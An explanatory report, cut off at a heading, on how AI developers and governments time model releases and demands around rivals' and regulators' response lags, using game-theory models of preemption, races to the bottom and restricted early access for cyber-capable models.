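# Timing AI releases and demands around other actors' responses

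## Who acts, who can respond, and how fast

Companies choose when to release powerful AI systems, and governments choose when to issue orders or make demands about them. These choices depend partly on how fast others can respond. A company may release a model early because its rivals need two months to match it, and an agency may hurry out an order because a court will need even longer to hear a challenge. A *move* is any release, restriction, withdrawal, order, demand or public commitment that others can respond to. The *response lag* is the time between a move and an effective response to it. *Coordinated responses*, which work only if several actors make them together, tend to be slower.

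### The actors

Frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models at a given time (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others), make most of the moves. They are also well placed to respond, since each can answer a rival's release by bringing forward its own or cutting prices without anyone else's permission.

Followers, many of them Chinese, publish *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run on their own machines. They usually respond to a closed model by releasing one that is nearly as good and that people can copy freely, but they can also hold back. In August 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to its new model GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models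 in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai was delaying the release of the weights while it completed safety work.

Executive agencies can test a model, ask for changes and sometimes issue orders. The testing bodies are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain. Testing takes weeks. Z.ai released an earlier model, GLM-5.2, on June 16, 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated July 8, but it includes a share value from July 17, so a month is the safer estimate. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, but it reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Infighting in Washington and confusion in the industry about how to measure AI risk have also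 slowed preparations against AI-assisted hacking, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

Legislatures can bind every company in their territory, including those that would refuse a voluntary pledge, but they need a majority and usually a lot of time. Once somebody sues, a court can suspend an order within days by granting a temporary injunction, though a final judgment may take years. Large customers can switch suppliers or delay a contract. When a government is a large customer, it can respond this way without passing a law. Employees can refuse work, resign or go to the press. One resignation seldom stops a release, but if most of a team leaves in the same week, the company may have nobody to run the launch. Employees therefore generally have to coordinate, which requires somebody to go first.

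### Some ideas from game theory

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which nobody wants to change their own choice if everyone else keeps theirs. For example, two cafés on the same street might both open at six in the morning. Each owner would rather open at eight if the other did too, but an owner who opened late alone would lose the early customers to the other café, so both keep opening at six.

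Expectations matter a great deal when a situation has more than one equilibrium. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to deploy a possibly unsafe AI product now or test it first. Under some conditions, the only equilibrium is for both firms to rush. Under others, that is one of several equilibria, and each firm rushes because it expects the other to. The paper calls this a race driven by fear of missing out. Because the firms are hypothetical, the result shows that such a race can happen, but not that any particular company is in one.

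People who move in turn can reason backwards from the last move. If one child cuts a cake and the other picks a piece, the first child knows the other will take the bigger piece, and so cuts evenly. A developer thinking of releasing a model before a regulator has decided on it can likewise ask whether the regulator will still want to pull the model once customers depend on it. If pulling it would by then leave the regulator worse off than leaving it alone, the threat to pull it was never very credible. The release is a *fait accompli*, a change made without others' agreement that they must either accept or bear the burden of reversing.

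Going first can be an advantage even when nobody is faster or better. Suppose two growers sell strawberries at the same market, where the price starts at £12 a crate and drops by £1 for every crate on sale. If each packs overnight without knowing what the other will bring, both do best with four crates. The price is then £4, and each grower takes £16. If one grower instead arrives early and sets out six crates, where the other can count them before packing, the second grower's best reply is three crates. The price is then £3, and the early grower takes £18 while the other takes £9. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed leaders and followers in the 1930s.

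The early grower keeps her advantage only if she leaves all six crates on the table. If the second grower is bringing three, she would earn more by selling four and a half than six. But if he expects her to put some back in the van, he will bring more than three. She therefore needs a *commitment*, a step that makes it hard to change course later, and he has to see it.

An *outside option* is what a party gets if the present negotiation fails. Someone with a second job offer can ignore a salary deadline that someone with rent due on Friday probably has to meet. Outside options also change over time. A customer who depends on one AI supplier today may have a decent substitute in six months, so a demand from that supplier is stronger now than it will be then.

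*Reversibility* pulls in two directions. A step that nobody can undo makes a strong commitment, but it also makes mistakes expensive. Choi and colleagues call deployment reversible if the firm can withdraw the product without further damage. Take a firm that earns 1 in each of two equally important periods if its product is safe, and loses 4 in any period when an unsafe product is on sale. By their formulas, immediate release is profitable if the chance that the product is unsafe is below one in three, provided that the firm can withdraw it after the first period. Without that possibility the limit drops to one in five. (The 4 is only the firm's own liability, and the harm to everyone else may be larger.)

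A developer can roughly reverse the release of a closed model because it runs the model on computers it controls and can shut off access, though this doesn't undo damage that users have already done. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses this control. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists monitoring, banning users, tightening safeguards and withdrawing the model among the things a developer can no longer do after publication.

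### The break-even lag

Suppose a mover gains *g* a month until a coordinated response arrives *L* months later, and then loses *c*. The total is *gL* − *c*, so the mover breaks even if the lag is *c*/*g* months and has a net gain if it is longer.

If *g* is $5 million a month and *c* is $12 million, the break-even lag is 2.4 months. If the others take three months to respond, the mover gains $15 million, loses $12 million and ends up $3 million ahead. If they take two months, the mover gains only $10 million and ends up $2 million behind.

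Surprise helps the mover by lengthening *L*, because other actors start their meetings and seek legal advice on the day of the move instead of a month before it. Consulting them beforehand shortens *L*, but it can also lower *c*, because they may settle for a milder response or get a change to the plan that removes half of their objection. If consultation cuts the lag from three months to two, the mover loses 5, so consultation is better than surprise only if *c* falls by more than 5. If *c* falls from 12 to 6, the mover ends up 4 ahead, compared with 3 from surprise, but if *c* falls only to 8, the mover ends up 2 ahead.

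Coordination also affects the response lag, *L*. Three agencies would need one, two and six months to act. If any one of them can stop the mover alone, the lag is one month and the mover loses 7. If all three must take part, the lag is six months and the mover comes out 18 ahead. So a mover benefits when more people must agree to a response, while a responder benefits from settling in advance who may act alone.

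This model is very simple, and some of its simplifications matter. A rival that matches a release ends the monthly gain but imposes no penalty, so *c* is zero and going first always earns something, before subtracting any losses from rushing. The monthly gain may also grow as users settle in. Finally, *L* has no end if the responders don't want to respond when the time comes.

### How long the lags are

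Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from March 14, 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on February 29, 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models, including Claude 3 Opus, led the index, and the median model led for about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

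Seven weeks is probably shorter than the time a rival company needs to respond. The Decoder reported that the lead "changed hands" 17 times, but some of those changes were between models from the same company. OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini, and GPT-5 later replaced o3-pro. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and estimates that a stricter rule would moderately lengthen several leads.

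Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, the followers here, lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This method favors the followers, because an open model counted as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of resamplings of the data. Requiring the open model to have a higher score gives a lag of six months.

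Four months looks like the low end of the range for how far open models trail the frontier. The average gap was 8 index points, and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to another calculation from Epoch AI. At that pace, a rough estimate of the gap is about seven months. The true gap may be longer still, since open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see in advance, and closed laboratories do not release everything they have. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

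The lag also depends on the skill. AISI found GLM-5.2 level in hacking with closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI found the same model level with a closed model four months older in cyber tasks and with one six months older overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities in October 2026. In a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photos, the lag in September was about seven months.

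These results come from different tests, so they are weak evidence that the gap first narrowed and then widened. AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Developers' own scores are a poor guide to the gap. Axios reported at GLM-5.3's launch that the model scored 84.5% on one benchmark for finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but Epoch later placed it half a year behind.

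How far models lag varies by country as well as by openness. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The newsletter ChinaTalk adds two months because American laboratories often use their best models internally before releasing them. The two months are the writer's own estimate, but the reasoning is sound, since a lag measured from the release date leaves out any time the developer had the model to itself.

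AISI treats the same lag as preparation time, a few months in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without the safeguards.

Governments can sometimes respond quickly, as when one responded to Anthropic's June 2026 release of Claude Fable 5 in three days. Legislation can take years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force 40 months later, in August 2024, with many of its duties due after that. If each model leads for seven weeks, more than 20 can lead in that time. A mover who gains 5 a month would collect 200 over those 40 months, so a penalty of 12 would not deter them. To deter anyone, the legislature would need a far larger penalty, or a rule that companies expect early and that also covers products already on sale.

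### Evidence about motive

Release dates are public, but companies' reasons for choosing them are harder to find out, and the evidence for those reasons comes in three grades.

Documents and on-the-record statements are the best evidence of why an actor chose its timing. An internal email from before the move is better evidence than a press release from after it, because the press release was written for the public. Even a sincere statement may give only one of several reasons. The public explanation for Z.ai's delay in releasing the GLM-5.3 weights is safety work. A delay would also suit a company that wanted to sell access to the model for a while, and the explanation doesn't show whether, or how much, that mattered.

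Unnamed sources rank below that. Such a person, known to the reporter but not the reader, may have sat in the meeting, or may have lost an argument there and want to publicize it. Another outlet's report adds support only if it has its own source rather than repeating the first story. A claim about motive that rests on unnamed sources should include the word "reportedly" every time it appears.

Dates alone are the weakest grade of evidence that one company timed a release around another's, and the most tempting to rely on. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with the same release date, February 5, 2026. But the same list has at least four OpenAI release dates and five Anthropic ones between January and the middle of June. If those dates were scattered at random over about 115 working days, the chance of at least one shared date would be about one in six.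 The match is therefore mildly suspicious at best, and even if one company did react to the other, we can't tell from the date which one reacted.

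## Releasing early to get ahead of rivals

A company may release a model in March, even though it would rather work on it until June, because it fears that a rival will release in May. Economists call this *preemption*, which means moving earlier than one otherwise would to keep a rival from moving first. It makes sense only if there is a *first-mover advantage*, a gain from moving before the rival that is separate from any difference in quality. Economists can use theory to work out when releasing early is worthwhile and roughly how much earlier a company would release.

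### How the fear of coming second moves a date

Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole set out the standard theory of preemption in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985). They asked when two competing firms would adopt a new technology if it became cheaper over time but was more profitable for the firm that adopted it first.

Suppose two AI companies each have a model that improves with further work. The company that releases first, in month *t*, earns 20 + 8*t* − *t*² million dollars. The company that releases second earns $27 million no matter when its rival released, because it is no longer racing anyone and can choose its best release date.

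Without a rival, the leader would release at month 4, when its payoff peaks at 36. But suppose both companies plan on month 4. Either could release three days sooner, at month 3.9, and earn 35.99 while the other drops to 27. The other company anticipates this and plans on month 3.8, and so on. Each earlier date lowers quality slightly but avoids the much larger loss from coming second. The leader still earns 32 at month 2, so the companies keep moving their releases earlier.

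The push to release earlier stops at month 1, where the leader earns 20 + 8 − 1 = 27, exactly what the follower gets. At month 0.9 the leader would earn only 26.4 and would rather let its rival go first. So one company releases in month 1 and the other is content to follow.

Going first in month 4 would earn a company 9 more than going second, but in month 1 it earns nothing extra. This is the "rent equalization" of the title, where "rent" is economists' term for the extra profit. If both companies could commit to waiting until month 4 and tossing a coin for who went first, each would expect 31.5 instead of 27. Without some commitment, neither has much reason to believe the other's promise to wait, since releasing a few days early would earn nearly 36.

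A smaller first-mover advantage leads to a later release. If the leader's constant is 14 instead of 20, its payoff in month 4 is 30, only 3 more than the follower's, and the two payoffs meet at about month 2.3. In this example, the leader's payoff falls short of its peak by the square of the number of months it gives up, so the release comes earlier by the square root of the advantage. An advantage of 9 brings the release forward by three months, and an advantage of 3 by about 1.7 months. If the constant is 11, there is no advantage and neither side has a reason to release early.

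All this assumes that the rival could release at any moment. A company that knows its rival can't be ready before month 3 can wait until just before then and earn almost 35. Knowing how far behind rivals are is therefore valuable, and a company that overestimates them will release earlier than it needs to.

### Where the advantage comes from

Choi and colleagues give several reasons why going first might help an AI company. People who use a model supply prompts and corrections that help improve it, which attracts more users. Customers who have built a model into their work, or whose AI assistant has learned their habits, find switching a nuisance. And a company with a better model can use it to write code and speed up work on the next one.

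That last reason supports building a model first but does little to support releasing it first, because a company can use its own model in-house without selling it. User data and switching costs do depend on release, but they take time to build up. Choi and colleagues also cite Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who argue that the data advantage may be weak when rivals can get similar data or when more data soon stops helping.

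### When firms race and when they wait for each other

Unlike the game above, the two-firm model of Choi and colleagues includes accidents. It runs over two periods. A safe product earns its maker 100 per period if nobody else is selling one. (The paper sets this profit at 1, which is multiplied by 100 here to make the numbers easier to read.) An unsafe product causes a catastrophe in the period of its release, and the firm pays a liability that may cover only part of the harm to society. The two firms' risks are correlated because AI companies build on similar methods and so tend to share flaws.

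A firm that releases in the first period learns for certain whether its product is safe, and withdraws it if not. A firm that waits spends the period on beta testing, a trial before public release. The test never flags a safe product as unsafe, but it catches an unsafe one only sometimes. If the rival has released in the meantime, the waiting firm also learns something about its own product from the result. Firms that start selling at the same time split profits and liabilities equally. A firm that released first and whose product proved safe keeps more than half of the market when its rival enters.

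Suppose that each product has a one-in-five chance of being unsafe, the liability is 450, the correlation between the risks is 0.5 and the test is perfect. Releasing for a single period then loses 10 on average, since 80% of 100 is 80 and 20% of 450 is 90. The test would reveal the same information without the loss, so the two firms together do best if both wait. Whether they actually wait depends on how much of the market a first mover keeps. By the paper's formulas, one firm's expected profit over the two periods is:

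| First mover's share in period 2 | Release, rival releases | Wait, rival releases | Release, rival waits | Wait, rival waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 39.0 | 40.4 | 37.6 | 44.0 |
| 60% | 39.0 | 36.8 | 41.2 | 44.0 |
| 70% | 39.0 | 29.6 | 48.4 | 44.0 |

At 70%, releasing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms release and earn 39 each, although they would have earned 44 each if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. At 55%, waiting is better whatever the rival does, so both firms wait.

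At 60%, each firm does best by copying the other. If each expects the other to wait, both wait and earn 44. If each expects the other to rush, both rush and earn 39, and neither can earn more by waiting alone. This is the race driven by fear of missing out, and it would end if each firm could convince the other that it will wait.

The correlation between the products' risks matters because a first mover benefits from its larger share only if both products are safe and the firms end up competing. This is more likely the more alike the products are. In this example, a first mover's share above about 66% means both firms are bound to race if the risks are unrelated. If the risks are identical, the threshold is 62.5%.

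These results depend heavily on the assumption that two firms releasing together each take half of the market and bear half of the liability. That is reasonable for harm that grows with the number of users, but less so for a catastrophe that a single bad release could cause at any scale. If each faced the full liability of 450 instead, a firm that released alongside a rival would lose 6 on average. Both firms would then wait in the 60% row, and only one would release early in the 70% row.

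#### Waiting for the other to find out

The opposite problem arises when the test is imperfect and the rival's experience is a good guide to whether a firm's own product is safe. Suppose the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a one-in-four chance that they are unsafe. The test catches 80% of unsafe products, the liability is still 450 and the first mover's share is 60%. If both firms release at once, each expects 18.75. If both wait, each expects 17.25. If only one releases, it expects 7.5, while the firm that waits expects 30 because it learns at the rival's expense whether its own product is safe. So both wait, and each ends up slightly worse off than if both had released.

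Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry because it falls short of what would maximize the firms' combined profits. But when a catastrophe would do great harm to society and the two periods count about equally, they find that society is best off if neither firm releases in the first period, so the firms' tendency to wait for each other benefits everyone else.

#### The three regimes

Choi and colleagues set the liability equal to one period's profit, then vary the first-mover advantage and the chance that the product is unsafe. If that chance is 60%, a race to the bottom can arise when the first mover keeps more than 75% of the market, and insufficient entry can arise when it keeps less. Once the chance passes two-thirds, no first-mover advantage is large enough to cause a race. Above about 73%, there is no distortion because the firms would hold back whether they competed or coordinated.

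These figures depend on a liability level chosen for convenience and don't measure how dangerous real models are. Each regime shows only which outcomes can arise, because the actual outcome also depends on the test and the correlation. Better testing does not steadily reduce the problem, since it makes firms less eager to release early but also strengthens the case for waiting. The map assumes that firms always reach the better outcome when more than one is possible. Without that assumption, races driven by fear of missing out can occur even where the map shows insufficient entry.

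For the firms to conflict in the model, a one-period release must also lose money on average, counting liability. If release is profitable on average, both firms release immediately, as they would if they were partners. So a company that expects little liability would release early even without a rival, and its early release is poor evidence of a race.

Choi and colleagues propose that a regulator first set liability so that the firms' joint interest matches society's. Full liability would be too high, because a firm doesn't collect all of the benefits either. If customers gain as much from a safe product as the firm does, the right liability is half the total harm. The regulator would then reduce the first-mover advantage or make the products less alike, for example by supporting open-weight models and giving academics access to computing power. Where that isn't enough, they suggest direct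 rules based on risk, such as the EU's AI Act. But high enough liability can stop a race by itself. In the 70% row, raising liability from 450 to 550 makes waiting the better choice whatever the rival does.

### What changes with other assumptions

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, stays closer to Fudenberg and Tirole. Two firms improve their models steadily, with diminishing returns, and the first to release takes a fixed share of the market. The harm a model does falls predictably the longer its maker works on it, and the firms ignore whatever harm remains. Under these assumptions, competing firms always release too early.

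In Qi's main numerical example, the first mover takes 70% of the market. The best release date for society is 2.64, in arbitrary units of time. A firm with no competitor would release at 2.40, and competition brings this forward to 0.38. Rivalry therefore accounts for almost nine-tenths of the gap between 2.64 and 0.38, and indifference to harm accounts for the rest. More competitors bring the release even further forward, because the followers have to share what the leader leaves. By the same formulas, a third firm moves the release to about 0.17, provided that the leader still takes 70%.

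The weak point is the assumption that more work makes a model safer. This fits a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes after another month of training. But if the danger lies in what the model does well, such as breaking into computers, another month of training may increase the harm.

Qi's most surprising claim, that a compulsory waiting period backfires, is not supported by the paper's own algebra. Firms would have to announce a finished model, freeze it for review and release it a fixed time later. Qi argues that they would announce earlier by exactly the length of the wait, so the public would get a less finished model on the same day as before. But a wait of equal length for everyone multiplies the leader's and the follower's payoffs by the same factor, which can't change the date at which the two are equal. Firms would therefore announce a model of the same quality on the day they would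 otherwise have released it, and the public would get it later. The preprint describes itself as preliminary and incomplete, and this result shouldn't be used in arguments about review periods until someone corrects it. Its case for minimum quality standards is stronger, since a firm that must reach a standard before release gains nothing by rushing out a model that falls short of it.

Qi also complicates the case for open-weight models. If a slower firm is about to give its model away, the leader's advantage will shrink, as Choi and colleagues hope. But a leader that expects this has a reason to release sooner and earn what it can first.

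In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) considers a much more extreme race, in which two sides compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do all human cognitive work. The result depends on the assumptions that the winner takes everything and that an unsafe system would ruin both sides equally, regardless of who deployed it.

Suppose that a side loses 10 by deploying a system, that the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and that an unsafe system would ruin both sides, a loss of 100 each. If a safe system is worth 20 to the side that deploys first, that side expects 16 in benefits, minus 20 for the risk of ruin and 10 for deploying, a total of −14. The other side bears the same risk and gets no benefits, so it expects −20. A side that is sure its rival will deploy would therefore rather deploy first. Both totals include the same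 20 for the risk of ruin, so the difference between them would still be 6 if ruin were a hundred times worse.

In this example, going first is better than coming second whenever a safe system is worth more than 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile in its own right only above 37.5. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". If the loss from ruin were 300 instead of 100, the upper limit would rise to 87.5 and the lower limit would stay at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

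This does not quite show that rational rivals must race, because mutual waiting is also an equilibrium under Tan's payoffs, just as in the 60% row of the table. If neither side deploys, both get zero, and a side that expects its rival to keep waiting would get −14 by deploying. Tan answers that the model begins with a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. The paper contrasts this with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the sides choose before the race whether to cooperate, and restraint is stable if the loss from failure exceeds the first-mover advantage. Tan does establish the narrower but still important point that the size of a shared disaster won't deter someone who is certain it is coming anyway.

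The pressure to release early gets worse when a side believes its own system is safer than its rival's. If it gives its system an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, going first is worth an extra 10 to it, because it thinks it is cutting the risk of a catastrophe with a harm of 100 by 10 percentage points. The value at which it would deploy falls from 12.5 to zero. Greater fear of disaster therefore makes such a side release sooner.

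Tan's remedies make the payoffs unequal again or less unequal, depending on which part of them causes the problem. A penalty that only the deploying side pays does not cancel out. In the example, a penalty of 200, twice one side's loss from ruin, would raise the deployment threshold to the level best for both sides together. Guaranteeing the loser 40% of the prize would have the same effect. Tan concedes that nobody could put up a bond worth twice the ruin of the world, and treats the figure as a direction to move in. The bond would also have to be forfeited upon release without independent certification, since there might be nobody left to collect it after a catastrophe.

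The models differ on whether higher stakes slow a race down. In Choi and colleagues' model they do, as long as the firm that releases the product bears the loss. In Tan's they don't, because the loss falls on everyone alike. In Qi's basic model the firms bear none of the loss, so the stakes matter only to society. The claim that danger will make companies careful therefore depends on an assumption about who will bear the loss. Tan's winner-takes-all prize also assumes a future system, since a frontier model today typically holds the lead for only weeks.

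### The launches of February and September 2026

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex came out within minutes of each other on February 5, 2026, though accounts of the exact gap vary. Nobody can train or test a model in a few minutes, so both companies must have already had a finished product and a prepared announcement. If either was trying to preempt the other, it could only have adjusted the hour of its release, or perhaps the day.

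It is also unclear how much a lead of a few minutes could help. It is too short for users to supply much data or for customers to become attached. It may decide which company the first headlines mention, but that advantage is far smaller than the one in the models above. The timing also fits nearly the opposite of preemption. One company may have had a model ready and held it back until its rival was about to launch, so that the rival would not get a day of undivided attention.

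Qi treats clusters of releases as evidence for the theory and says that four frontier models came out within six days in November 2025. The dates in the paper don't quite fit within six days. xAI's Grok 4.1 appeared on November 17 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, and the paper dates OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to a span beginning on November 12. More seriously, the model doesn't clearly predict clusters. Qi says that both firms release at the same early moment, but calculates that moment by assuming that the follower waits for its own best date. In the numerical example, the leader would then release at 0.38 and the follower much later, at 2.40.

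A company's reaction to a rival's move is better evidence. According to Qi, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman declared a "Code Red" in December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken ChatGPT on major benchmarks, and moved staff and money to speed up the next release. Employees who asked for delays were reportedly overruled. Qi gives no reference for either claim. If the claims are true, they show competitive pressure on a release date, of a kind that could cut into testing. But Google had already released its model, so OpenAI was hurrying to catch up with a rival's release rather than to get ahead of one.

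OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Reuters reported that month that Anthropic was weighing a release to counter it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. The Reuters report is better evidence of a link between the two launches than a shared date would be.

Anthropic could have weighed Astra's release without choosing its own date because of it. The nineteen days between the two releases were enough time to bring forward a launch or shorten a round of testing, but hardly enough to create a frontier model, so Opus 5.5 must have been well advanced when Astra appeared. Anthropic may have released it sooner than planned, or it may have kept to its schedule and treated Astra's launch as one more reason to go ahead.

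In Fudenberg and Tirole's game, a follower has no reason to hurry, because its payoff doesn't depend on when the leader moved. A hurried counter-release makes sense only if the follower loses something each week it stays in second place, for example because customers are signing contracts with the leader. If the report is right, the September case suggests that Anthropic thought it was losing something by waiting. That is a reason to respond quickly, but the sequence of events doesn't show whether Anthropic would also have rushed to get ahead of Astra.

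### Do rivals lose when a competitor launches?

If a launch takes users away from rivals, companies have good reason to fear launching second. Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues looked for this effect in *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* and did not find it. They compared the 30 days before each of 15 major launches with the 30 days after, using worldwide app-store data on seven AI assistants from the market research firm Sensor Tower, covering May 2023 to December 2025.

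Total daily users rose around every launch, by 13.7% on average. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, Claude's daily users roughly doubled, but ChatGPT's also increased, and the market grew by 8.2%. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the market grew by 19.1%, and Claude also gained users. Total revenue rose around every launch too, by 12% on average, but total downloads rose around only half of them.

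The study shows that launches coincided with growth, but not that they caused it, because the market was already expanding fast. In late March 2025, before o3 came out, ChatGPT was at times adding five million daily users each day. Usage would therefore have been higher in the month after the launch than in the month before, even if o3 had attracted nobody.

Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that launches close together have overlapping 30-day windows, so the study can credit several launches with the same growth. The problem looks large. Fifteen separate months of 13.7% growth would have multiplied the market nearly sevenfold, but the paper's figures for ChatGPT's users and market share imply that it grew less than fourfold over the whole period. Unless the market shrank between launches, the study must have counted much of the growth more than once.

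The data cover only phones and tablets, so they also leave out business contracts and developers who use a model in their own software through a programming interface. These customers matter a great deal for the launches of 2026, and a coding model such as GPT-5.3-Codex competes largely for them. A software company that moves its work to one supplier may well take it away from another, and no app store would record the change.

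Preemption can persist even if every launch enlarges the market. In the worked example, suppose that a boom adds 10 to both the leader's and the follower's payoffs. The follower now earns 37, but the two payoffs are still equal in month 1, so the release comes as early as before. The timing depends on how much better it is to lead than to follow, and a growing market does not by itself reduce that advantage. The advantage would shrink if the publicity from a launch helped followers more than the leader. For example, adding 4 to the follower's payoff alone delays the release from month 1 to about month 1.8.

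A company can also lose market share while gaining users. ChatGPT's daily users more than tripled over the period, from 122 million to 392 million, while its share of the market fell from 89% to about 79%. Google's Gemini gained almost three percentage points from three launches combined. Cohen and colleagues attribute part of ChatGPT's continuing lead to its being the first AI assistant most people tried. This is evidence of a lasting first-mover advantage, but ChatGPT gained that advantage by opening a new market in 2022, so we can infer little from it about the benefit of launching a slightly better model a week before a rival.

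Daniel McCarthy, who co-wrote the study, sees the same expansion in a later episode. In late February 2026, after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, millions of users moved toward Claude in the "QuitGPT" movement. McCarthy is quoted in the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026) as saying that OpenAI's active users stayed about level while Anthropic's rose sharply. However, this was a boycott rather than a launch, and a level count could still be a setback for a company used to rapid growth. OpenAI may have lost many users and replaced them with newcomers.

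The researchers expect the present coexistence to weaken as growth slows. With fewer new customers, a leader would have to take more of its gains from its rivals' customers. In the worked example, if this lowered the follower's payoff from 27 to 20 and left the leader's unchanged, the release would move from month 1 to month 0, before either company had done any of the further work.

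## Giving selected users access before everyone else

In a *restricted release*, a company gives selected users access to a model before the general public, or instead of it. For a model that can find security flaws in software, the order of access can matter more than the date. If hospitals and hackers get the model at the same time, neither has a head start, whether the release is in June or September. If hospitals get it in June and everyone else gets it in September, the hospitals have three months to repair their systems.

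### The 90-day window

Security researchers faced this problem long before AI. A researcher who finds a *vulnerability*, a flaw that attackers could use to break into a system, usually reports it privately to the software's maker and publishes the details after a fixed period. This gives the maker time to write a *patch*, an update that removes the flaw. The industry norm is 90 days, sometimes with another 30, according to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May progress report on the company's security program, describes a similar rule, but if a patch is ready early, the details come out about 45 days after the patch is released, so that users have time to install it.

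Publishing a software flaw immediately would give attackers the details before there was a patch, but if nobody ever published it, the maker could put off the repair indefinitely. Landolt and colleagues cite a 2008 model by Arora, Telang and Xu in which the best deadline for publishing is between these two extremes.

The window protects people only if attackers don't already know about the flaw, the maker can patch it before attackers find it, and users install the patch before attackers can use it to work out what the flaw was. AI makes all three conditions harder to meet. Attackers with a capable model can easily find the same flaw on their own, and Landolt and colleagues say that working backwards from a patch to a usable attack now takes hours instead of days or weeks.

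If secrecy no longer buys defenders much time, an AI developer may still be able to, by giving them the model first.

### A game between developer, defender and attacker

*The Oracle's Gambit* treats this as a Stackelberg game, with the developer as leader. The developer commits to a number of weeks during which only the defender has the new model. Zero weeks is an ordinary public release. The developer can also choose an embargo, which leaves both sides with the previous model.

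The defender and attacker then compete over one to three flaws for 48 weeks. Each attempts one step a week, and a better model raises the chance that the step succeeds. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then take nine weeks to install it, based on an industry average of 63 days. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working attack, or work backwards from a patch the defender has shipped. Once the attack is ready, it does damage every week in proportion to the share of computers still unpatched.

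Finally, the developer calculates its payoff, which is the defender's welfare minus a penalty for every week it keeps the model from the public.

Take Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose predecessor in the study is Claude Opus 4.6. Landolt and colleagues estimate that someone using Mythos Preview has a 31% chance of finding a given flaw each week, so finding it takes 1/0.31, or about 3.2 weeks, on average. Adding up the steps in this way for a single flaw gives these average times:

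| Policy | Attack ready | Patch shipped | Defender's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release (both use Mythos Preview) | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | −3.1 weeks |
| Embargo (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | −1.5 weeks |
| Early access (only the defender uses Mythos Preview) | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | +1.5 weeks |

The last row assumes that early access lasts at least 12 weeks, and all three rows leave out the attacker's option of copying from a patch. Public release saves the attacker 4.6 weeks and the defender only three. An embargo slows the attacker without putting the defender ahead. Early access puts the defender ahead, but it only reduces the damage because users need nine weeks to install the patch.

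The full model also allows for luck, and its main results are for two flaws. Landolt and colleagues first gave both sides the same AI model. When both sides had Mythos Preview instead of the older GPT-4o, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's welfare rose only slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22. (One unit is the damage from a week of attacks through one flaw when nobody has the patch.) They call this a Red Queen's race, after the *Through the Looking-Glass* character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had only Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare rose to −9.47 and the attack frequency fell to 0.26.

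The best period of early access in this case is 24 weeks, which improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 compared with public release. The assumed delay penalty of 0.05 a week adds up to 1.2 over that period, leaving the developer with a net gain of about 2.3. Another 24 weeks would add a further 1.2 to the penalty and less than 0.3 to the defender's welfare.

#### How far to trust the numbers

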